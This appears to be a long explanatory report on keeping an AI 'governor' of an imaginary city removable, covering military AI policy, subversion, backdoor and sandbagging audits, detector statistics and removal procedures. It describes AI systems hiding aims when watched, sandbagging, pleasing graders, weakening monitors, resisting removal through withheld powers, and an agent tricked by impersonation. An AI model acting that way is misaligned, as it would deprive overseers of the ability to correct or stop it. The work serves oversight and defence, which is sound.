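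The same batteries did their main job well. A 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. When friendly flights are this common, an error rate that looks excellent in a test can still be too high. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for an enemy would have wrongly engaged about four, alongside the nine correct engagements.

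These cases suggest a limited exception to the rule that a person must decide to fire. A machine may reasonably fire by itself at incoming missiles, which have nobody inside, if it defends a fixed area for a limited time and a person can stop it. A mistake then usually wastes only an interceptor. When aircraft carrying people are in the same airspace, the defender needs either a reliable way to tell them from missiles or a person with enough time and independent information to refuse to fire. The exception does not justify automatic retaliation or an AI that chooses whom to attack.

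### What governments have promised by December 2026

The American rules on nuclear weapons are probably weaker than most people would expect. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section is a statement of policy, and its heading is "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

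Senator Edward Markey's broader amendment, in the Congressional Record (2024), would have kept a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" makes a large difference because Petrov's whole job was to inform, and a government could replace everyone in his position with software without clearly violating the text that Congress passed.

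Markey's wording matched a rule the Biden administration had adopted for its own agencies in a framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25. President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That standard is sensible for a logistics program, but corrective action would come too late for a missile.

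Some members of Congress want an outright ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed one in March 2026, and her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) says the decision should belong "solely with the Commander in Chief". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar prohibition into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the draft would still allow AI to select targets for nuclear weapons. The prohibition will become law only if the final act includes it.

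The main American rule for other weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It exempts defences against sudden or saturating attacks on bases and ships from its special senior review, as long as a person supervises them and they do not target people. This exemption is close to the exception that the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases support.

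The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version listed jamming, decoys and supply-chain tampering among the possible causes of failure. These correspond to the faulty and the subverted governor in the imaginary city. The list does not include a weapon that works as built but pursues aims of its own, an omission that was reasonable in 2012 but is less so now.

Trump's memorandum ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the complaint about the old version is that it lacks specific testing rules for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. This matters because an AI governor may never own a weapon but could choose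 the targets for everyone else's.

The Senate committee's draft would add more exact duties, requiring autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention or termination, a fail-safe for manual control, and a record of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. But the office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and the Pentagon is now setting it up. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had issued deadlines for the work.

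### Promises between rivals

A country that fears an enemy's faster machines has a reason to remove its own people from weapons decisions, so promises between rivals matter more here than promises at home. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The sentence the White House published had no definitions or means of verification, and it covered only that decision, not the warnings a leader would rely on to make it.

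According to the American account, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent at greater length, including his statement that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These two statements are hard to reconcile. If humans must take part in every military decision, a Patriot in automatic mode violates the agreement. If the agreement covers only major actions, somebody has to decide which actions are major, which is difficult because a small strike can start a large war.

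The press reports of this agreement rest on Bessent's remarks to CNBC. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For example, "involved" could mean that a person approves each action or only watches. Compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were well written. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a weapon waits for human approval, and a software update can change whether it does. The agreement still helps, because a general who wants to automate a launch decision now has to argue against his own president's stated position.

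Negotiations on a wider treaty have stalled. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

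Even allied governments use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard of "human judgment" with Britain's "meaningful human control" and NATO's requirement of clear human responsibility. The difference matters because a person can be responsible for a weapon without having had any chance to stop it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was about who may set such limits. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

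Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's risk label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

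No government wants a supplier to be able to switch off its defences in a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how a country fights. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a military AI system, and to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. But a supplier's refusal is also one of the few checks from outside the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within that chain and not with an outside regulator. A commander who wanted an obedient army of machines would therefore also control the safeguard against it.

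A contract is a poor way to keep weapons under human control. The Pentagon can buy a different model from a company that doesn't ask for limits on its use, and a company that does may change its terms. A city that wants people to control its armed drones should write that into law and build it into the drones, whatever the supplier prefers.

### Which other powers to withhold

An AI that controls weapons is dangerous because the harm they do is irreversible, the harm can happen faster than people can react, and the AI can use them to resist removal. A council can examine every other power it might delegate for the same three dangers.

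People should keep any power that an AI could use to prevent its own removal, even if the power looks harmless. The AI should not control its own code, because it could undo a correction or hide a fault. It should not issue the passwords that staff would need to lock it out. If it runs the electricity grid, people need a separate way to cut the supply to its servers, and the AI must not be able to black out the building where the council meets. It should not choose or train its successor either, since it could pass on a hostile aim or a hidden loyalty that would outlast its removal.

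Deciding whether to withhold a power from the AI takes more judgement when its effects are irreversible or fast. Ambulance dispatch is both, but the city may still be better off leaving it to the AI. The council should therefore compare the harm a single failure could do before someone stops it with the harm of having people do the job. Often the council can withhold just the dangerous part of a power and leave the rest to the AI. For example, the AI can dose chlorine around the clock if the pump is too small to poison anyone.

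| Power | Can people undo a bad decision? | Time to react | Use against removal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between departments | Mostly | Days | Paying for guards or outside servers | AI, with a human veto on large transfers |
| Dosing chlorine | Not above a toxic dose | Minutes to hours | As a threat | AI, within limits built into the pump |
| Sending ambulances | Not for the patient | Minutes | As a threat | AI, with a supervisor who can override |
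| Demolishing buildings | No | Weeks | Little | AI proposes, council approves |
| Using armed force | No | Seconds | Direct | People |
| Its code, passwords and electricity | Perhaps not | Seconds | Direct | People |
| Choosing its successor | With difficulty | Months | Direct | People |

The council also has to consider how the AI's powers combine. Payment authority by itself could let the AI rent servers in another country or hire a private security firm, and either would give it something the council had withheld. The bank can refuse such payments unless a named official approves them. Police dispatch needs a similar exception. The AI can send a car to a burglary, but a person should decide whether to send officers to the council chamber or the server room, since people would go there to remove the AI.

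## Deciding what counts as grounds for removal

Once people control the weapons, passwords and electricity, the city can remove its AI, but the council still has to decide when removal is justified. The four-minute delay in the eastern district could come from an outdated map, a bribed contractor or a hostile aim, and each leaves different evidence.

### Evidence for each failure

Faulty code is the easiest ground to prove because engineers can reproduce the failure by replaying the recorded emergency calls on a copy of the system. If the delays disappear when they delete the closed bridge from the map and return when they put it back, the map is the cause. A reproducible fault can still be deliberate, so if the map is wrong only in streets where a private ambulance company sells subscriptions, the council should ask who edited it.

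Subversion can leave traces in the system's files and in other people's records. When the city installs the AI, an outside body can store a cryptographic hash of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of those numbers does, so anyone can later check whether the running model is the one the council approved. The use of stolen passwords shows up in logins from unusual places or payments nobody ordered, as long as the bank and the network operator keep their own logs.

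Neither check helps if the adversary planted the behaviour before the city took the fingerprint, for example by poisoning the training data. Auditors then have to find the input that switches the hidden behaviour on. They can send pairs of test calls that differ in one detail, such as the caller's district, and compare the responses. This works only if they have some idea what to vary. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years.

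If an AI has hostile aims but nobody has tampered with it, its fingerprint will match and its access logs will be clean, so the best evidence is a difference between how it behaves when it knows people are watching and when it believes they aren't. Suppose auditors announce that they will monitor 400 calls from the east, and secretly monitor another 400. If ambulances are late for 12% of the announced calls and 20% of the secretly monitored ones, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries.

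Even this gap would not prove that the AI had a hostile aim. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. People at the company were responsible for the deception, rather than any aim of the cars themselves. A bribed contractor could write the same trick into the dispatch system. The gap might also arise because ambulance crews drive faster when they know that someone is timing them.

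The absence of a gap is no easier to interpret, because the AI may have worked out that the secret calls were tests too. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, reduced the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may not exist outside tests.

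Training can also teach a model to please whoever grades its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint experiments with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions as training by reward continued. An auditor is a kind of grader, so an AI governor with this habit would do well in audits because it was trying to please the auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. A council that requires proof of a hostile aim before removing an AI may therefore never get that proof.

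### What audits for hidden behaviour have found

Researchers test auditors by planting a secret in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model that the programs that score answers in training have certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit those biases even when its answers got worse. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its secret. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. If a city buys an AI governor without the right to inspect its weights and training data, the city's auditors will be in the same position as the fourth team.

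Software auditors are cheaper than expert teams but so far less reliable. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same model. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour that the models do not admit to when asked, including secret loyalty to a country. Auditing success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how hard they had trained the model to hide it. A detector's score against a carelessly hidden secret is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a careful adversary.

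The most worrying result for a city comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. An AI governor might sandbag to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably tell which, partly because a sandbagging model can imitate a model that is actually weaker. Training the models on correct answers brought out hidden ability, sometimes after a single example, but it could also improve honest models, making them look as if they had been sandbagging.

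Some detectors have much better scores. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a program that checks whether a model's answers have drifted from a safe baseline. It takes less than a second per answer, so a city could run it all day. The paper tested it on one model with a planted backdoor, and leaves for future work tests on more than 1,000 responses and on subtler behaviour such as slipping flaws into code. The size of the test matters because no false alarms in 20 harmless responses is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate as high as 14%, while none in 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.3%.

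The researchers in all these experiments could check their answers because they or their colleagues had planted the secret. Nobody can do this for an aim that arose by itself in training, so the detection rates may not carry over to hostile aims.

### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has subverted a city's AI, and that a detector catches 90% of subverted systems but also flags 5% of sound ones. Of 10,000 such cities, 100 have a subverted AI, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound systems. So 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

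If the city adds a second, independent detector with the same error rates and acts only when both raise an alarm, it will flag 81 subverted systems and about 25 sound ones. The chance that an alarm is true rises to about 77%, but the city misses 19 subverted systems instead of 10. Requiring a third such detector to agree would raise the chance to 98%, but the city would miss 27.

These gains depend on the detectors making independent mistakes. Two detectors built on the same AI model will often flag the same harmless behaviour. If the second repeats one in five of the first one's false alarms, instead of one in twenty, only 45% of the alarms they agree on are correct. If it repeats half of them, the figure falls to 25%. Two copies of the same detector always agree, so the city pays twice as much and still only 15% of the alarms are correct, the same as with one detector.

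It is worse for detectors to share records than to share a model, because a subverted governor can falsify any records it writes. If its falsified records set off alarms no more often than a sound governor's would, neither an alarm nor silence changes the 1% chance of subversion, however many detectors agree. Silence from one working detector would have lowered that chance to about 0.1%. AI agents have already weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour, so the city should not assume this is unlikely. At least one detector should use records the AI cannot edit, such as the arrival times that hospitals write down and the telephone company's call log.

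An alarm also means more when there are other reasons for suspicion. If a contractor's unexplained wealth had already raised the chance of subversion to 10%, a single alarm from the original detector would raise it to 67%.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who can see inside the company that makes the AI are best placed to build independent detectors. Two large developers announced arrangements to give outsiders this access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish,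 but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much that last power matters. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether AI has hidden aims. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected.

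Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the METR review under older terms, but redacted nothing. The review relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written. Evaluators who see more secrets have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report can rest on better evidence than a complete one, though readers can't check that evidence.

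OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the research group Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access it got was "not comparable" to that. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

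Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

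Critics object that the evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approves, and cannot read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Her objection is also strong for the city, because auditors there would need to talk freely to the ambulance crews.

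Limits on publication would do less harm in the city if the people who decide on removal could read the auditors' full findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a council could demand the same from anyone who audits its AI governor. The council should also let auditors test the pump controls and dispatch software together with the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

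### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the event or evidence that justifies suspending or removing the AI. The simplest trigger is a single grave event, such as the AI ordering a toxic dose of chlorine or trying to change its own passwords. People can act on it without first working out the AI's motive. This kind of trigger catches sudden failures but misses harm that builds up slowly, and an enemy with a stolen password could stage the event to get a sound AI removed.

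People can also disagree about whether an event was serious. Perez recounts that the American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was based on one demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The public model returned 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

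Small deviations can together be grounds for action even when none would be enough alone. Suppose the east makes 1,000 emergency calls a month and ambulances are normally late for 100 of them. A monthly limit of 130 late ambulances would catch most serious faults and would rarely be exceeded by chance. But a governor that knew the limit could keep the number at 115. Over a year, that would make 180 more late ambulances than normal, far more than chance could explain. The council therefore needs a yearly limit as well.

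Counting deviations can mislead if the council tracks too many figures. If it watches 100, each with a one in a thousand chance of crossing its limit by luck in any month, at least one will do so in about 70% of years. A faction that wants to depose the AI can wait for a figure to cross its limit and ignore the other 99.

A scheduled audit catches faults that nobody was looking for, and setting its date in advance prevents the AI's opponents from timing it for a bad week. It misses faults that start afterwards and anything the AI hides while auditors are there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Some audits should therefore come without notice, and some should take place while the supplier is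 still training the governor's next version. Whoever writes the test can abuse it by making it impossible to pass or by leaking the questions to the supplier. Frequent audits also raise the chance of failing a sound governor. With a 5% false alarm rate, a sound governor tested every month will fail at least once in 46% of years.

Removal for loss of confidence requires no proof. Parliaments dismiss governments on this basis, and it is the only trigger that works against a hostile AI too careful to leave evidence. But it doesn't work against an AI that stays popular by making its performance look better than it is, and it is the easiest trigger to abuse. A rival supplier could spread rumours, or residents could panic after one bad night. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so a majority united only by dislike of the incumbent cannot do it. The city could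 adopt a version of this rule for permanent removal, with the old human department as an eligible successor. Using the rule for suspension would be dangerous, because a failed AI would stay in charge while people argued over its replacement.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that proposals in California and Congress in November 2026 relied on undefined phrases such as "serious and immediate danger", so whoever held the emergency powers would have to decide under pressure what those phrases covered.

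### How much proof to require

American police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but a court can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, suspending an AI governor should require less evidence than removing it, because a mistaken suspension is much easier to undo.

How strong the evidence of failure must be to justify suspending an AI depends on how well the city can run without it. In the fifty-year example, a sound AI is worth 1.5 a year, human rule 1 and a failed AI −5. If *p* is the chance that the AI has failed, leaving it in charge is worth 1.5 − 6.5*p* a year. Human rule is better once *p* exceeds 7.7%, so a single alarm, which puts *p* at 15%, is enough to justify suspension. But if the city has let its dispatchers go and suspension would bring chaos worth −2 a year, *p* has to exceed 54%, so the city has to wait until failure is more likely than not.

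Permanent removal can wait for much better evidence because a suspended AI is no longer doing harm. Waiting also helps because the first account of an incident is often wrong. Perez notes that OpenAI initially attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a single system. Reports five weeks later described roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages.

The council could set standards like these, assuming that its staff can take over:

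| Decision | Chance that the AI has failed | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Override single decisions and investigate | No minimum | A complaint from an ambulance crew |
| Suspend the affected function | 10% | One alarm, or one grave event |
| Return the AI to office | Below 10% | A cause that engineers have found, fixed and tested |
| Remove it permanently for cause | 90% | Several independent sources, at least one of which the AI could not have altered |

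If the eastern delay comes from the closed bridge, overriding single dispatches is enough, and nobody needs to suspend anything.

Suppose instead that replaying the calls doesn't explain the AI's behavior, and one detector raises an alarm. The chance of subversion is now 15%, and the council suspends the AI from dispatch. A second detector, which uses the hospitals' arrival times, also raises an alarm, and the chance rises to 77%. That is still too low for permanent removal, but the AI stays out of dispatch while investigators look for whoever did it. If they find the bribed contractor, the city can rebuild the system and put it back to work. Permanent removal makes sense only if nobody can establish how he got in or whether a clean copy exists.

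The standards are hardest to apply if the AI's aim is hostile. The gap between announced and secret calls might raise the estimated chance of hostility to 40%, and further tests might never change that estimate, because the AI now recognises them. If the council had to reinstate any governor whose guilt it couldn't prove, it would be accepting an expected value of −1.1 a year instead of the 1 a year expected from human rule. So the AI should stay suspended until the chance of failure drops below 10%, or until the ordinance that gave it power expires and the council declines to renew it.

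Opponents could exploit this by keeping a vague suspicion alive for years. The council can make that harder by holding a public vote on each extension, after an outside evaluator has published an estimate of the risk. Some needless suspensions will still happen, but the city loses only 0.5 for each year of suspension, a twelfth of what it loses by leaving a failed AI in charge for a year.

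## Deciding who may order removal

Somebody has to apply these standards of proof. If the mayor alone decides whether the chance of failure has passed 10%, the AI stays in office for as long as that suits the mayor. If every councillor has to agree, a failed AI may go on running the city while they argue. Countries face the same problem with presidents and prime ministers. Their four main solutions differ in how quickly they work, what they require someone to prove, and how easy they are to abuse.

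### How people remove human rulers

Impeachment is a formal accusation of serious wrongdoing, followed by a decision on removal. In *Removal of Presidents*, a guide for people who write constitutions, Abebe (2022) finds that two bodies often have to agree to impeachment, each by more than a simple majority. This takes time, but a country can suspend the president's powers in the meantime. South Korean presidents lose theirs as soon as the National Assembly impeaches them, and the Constitutional Court then decides whether to remove them from office. The court took 63 days to reinstate Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 and 111 days to remove Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025.

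The city could copy this arrangement. The council would vote on a charge, the AI would lose its powers at once, and an independent tribunal would hear the evidence. The charge should concern an act, such as breaking the ordinance, because an AI's motive may be impossible to prove.

No American president has lost office through impeachment. *How Leaders Come and Go*, an essay in the Michigan State Law Review, suggests that the formality of the process deters Congress from using it, because members dread putting on record that the country elected someone unfit. In 1974, Republicans who said they were ready to convict Richard Nixon advised him to resign instead. Human rulers often leave informally like this, because most care about their reputations and want to stay out of prison. A hostile AI may care about neither, so the city can't count on it to resign. Councillors might also feel a similar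 dread about removing the AI, because they would be admitting that they had appointed a bad governor.

Broad grounds for impeachment seem to do less harm than one might expect. Argentina's constitution allows impeachment for "poor performance", and Abebe reports no evidence that such vague wording has led to more impeachments. Their effect depends heavily on the rest of the procedure. Ecuador's assembly can remove a president over a "severe political crisis" by a two-thirds vote, but it can try this only once in a legislative term, and if it succeeds, its own members must also stand for election again. Councillors would think harder about deposing a sound AI if they had to face the voters afterwards.

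A finding of incapacity requires no wrongdoing, so it can be much faster. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the United States constitution, the vice-president takes over as soon as he and most of the cabinet declare in writing that the president cannot do the job. If the president disputes this and they insist, Congress has 21 days to decide, and only a two-thirds vote in both houses keeps him out. Ecuador's congress abused such a rule in 1997. President Abdalá Bucaram's opponents lacked the two-thirds majority they needed to impeach him, so they declared him mentally incapable by 44 votes to 34, without a medical examination.

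For an AI, a board of engineers would take the place of the doctors. This would work well for an error like the closed bridge on the map, because the board could act without finding anyone at fault. But a hostile AI could pass any test of competence, so the board would be a poor safeguard against one. The board should exclude the supplier's engineers, who would be judging their own product.

In a recall, voters can remove an office-holder before the end of the term without particular grounds. Residents could petition for a vote on the AI in the same way, but the process is slow. In California in 2003, more than six months passed between the start of the petition against Governor Gray Davis and the vote that removed him. A recall would also do little for the eastern district, because most voters live elsewhere and their ambulances arrive on time. And an AI that controls the budget could try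 to win support by repairing many roads in the month before the vote.

A vote of no confidence needs no grounds either, and can be over in days. In Germany, where the motion has to name a successor, 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. The opposition tried to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt this way in April 1972 and fell two votes short. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later wrote that his service had paid one deputy 50,000 marks for his vote. A council could dismiss an AI just as quickly if it had someone ready to take over. But if the city has let its own staff go, the only ready successor may be another AI, and requiring the motion to name a successor would then favour whoever owns one.

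### Everyone's consent, or anyone's

A constitution can only state whose votes should count, but engineers can build such a rule into an AI's controls, so that the system stops only when the right people enter their passwords. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider an AI that serves several stakeholders, meaning people or institutions with a say in how it runs. They suggest that some systems should perhaps shut down only with every stakeholder's consent, and others on the order of any one stakeholder. They leave open which systems belong in which group.

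Any stakeholder can stop an AI that needs all of their passwords to keep running, but if it needs all of their passwords to shut down, a single stakeholder can keep it running by withholding theirs.

A unilateral right to stop the AI helps people who distrust one another. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one research institute worries about the risks another will take with a new AI, so each gives the other some control over its own system. They compare this to a hiring committee that rejects a candidate because one member strongly objects, since the objection may point to a problem for the whole company. Similarly, in the city, the ambulance crews might be the only people who had noticed the delays in the east.

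A person who can stop a system without anyone else's approval may do it too often. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) studied AI agents that talked to people on a chat server. When two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

A stakeholder can also use the right to order removal as a threat. Critch and Krueger warn that a malicious person could easily abuse access to the shutdown mechanism of an AI that society depends on. They would give access only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable. But if the mayor holds the power to revoke access, the mayor can cancel everyone else's and keep the AI in office. Revoking access should therefore take at least as many votes as removing the AI.

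Requiring everyone's consent protects the city from panic and blackmail, but it also lets the AI, or whoever has subverted it, block removal by winning over only one person.

### Nine keyholders

The city can choose a number between one and all. Suppose the ordinance names nine keyholders, whose consent counts towards an order of removal: the leaders of the two largest parties on the council, a judge, the city auditor, the heads of the fire and water departments, a hospital director, a delegate of the ambulance crews, and a resident drawn by lot. Each votes for a warranted removal with a chance *p* of 0.8, and for an unwarranted one with a chance of 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance of getting at least *k* votes is

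C(9, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *i*), added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = 9,

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* keyholders out of nine.

The AI's side might bribe or deceive two keyholders into never voting for removal, so that all the votes have to come from the other seven. Or a faction that wants the AI removed might control two keyholders' votes, and would then need two fewer from the other seven.

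| Votes needed | Warranted removal succeeds | The same, if the AI's side has captured two | Unwarranted removal happens | The same, if two belong to a faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost always | Almost always | 61% | Always |
| 3 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 5.3% | 52% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% | 0.09% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 74% | 21% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 13% | Never | Almost never | Almost never |

Five votes is the best threshold here for permanent removal, because it still works fairly well whichever side has captured two keyholders. Requiring seven votes protects better against a faction, but a warranted removal would then fail about a quarter of the time with no keyholders captured, and about four times in five if the AI's side had captured two. Two vacant posts would hinder removal as much as two bribed keyholders, so the city must fill vacancies quickly.

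Three votes are enough for a brief suspension but too few for permanent removal. If the city's staff can take over, the city loses only a twelfth as much from a needless suspension as from leaving a failed AI in charge for the same time. Permanent removal does more harm if it is a mistake. With the figures from the fifty-year example, twenty years of needless human rule instead of a replaceable AI would lose the city more than the value of seven years of human rule.

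A low threshold also lets people act at night. If only four keyholders answer their phones, at least three of them will vote for a warranted suspension 82% of the time. Under a five-vote rule, suspension would be impossible until a fifth keyholder answered.

A three-vote rule is vulnerable to repeated attempts. If the AI's opponents force a vote every month, they have a 48% chance of suspending a sound AI at least once in a year, and a faction with two keyholders would win about half the votes. Ecuador allows only one attempt per legislative term. In the same spirit, the city could forbid a second suspension on the same evidence and let each suspension lapse after fourteen days unless five keyholders vote in public to extend it.

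These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. Suppose a forged record fools all nine in one out of twenty unwarranted cases. Removal then happens in at least 5% of unwarranted cases at every threshold, and raising the threshold from five to seven hardly reduces that rate, while still making warranted removals harder. Independence also depends on who appoints the keyholders. If the mayor picks five of them, a five-vote rule may give the mayor the sole power of removal.

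### Checking that an order is genuine

A threshold is useless if a stranger can pass for a keyholder. Shapira and colleagues tested impersonation on an agent called Ash, which took instructions from its owner, Chris, on a chat server. One of the researchers, who had no authority over Ash, changed his display name to "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number did not match the owner's and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted him as the owner. It went along with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let him reassign administrative access.

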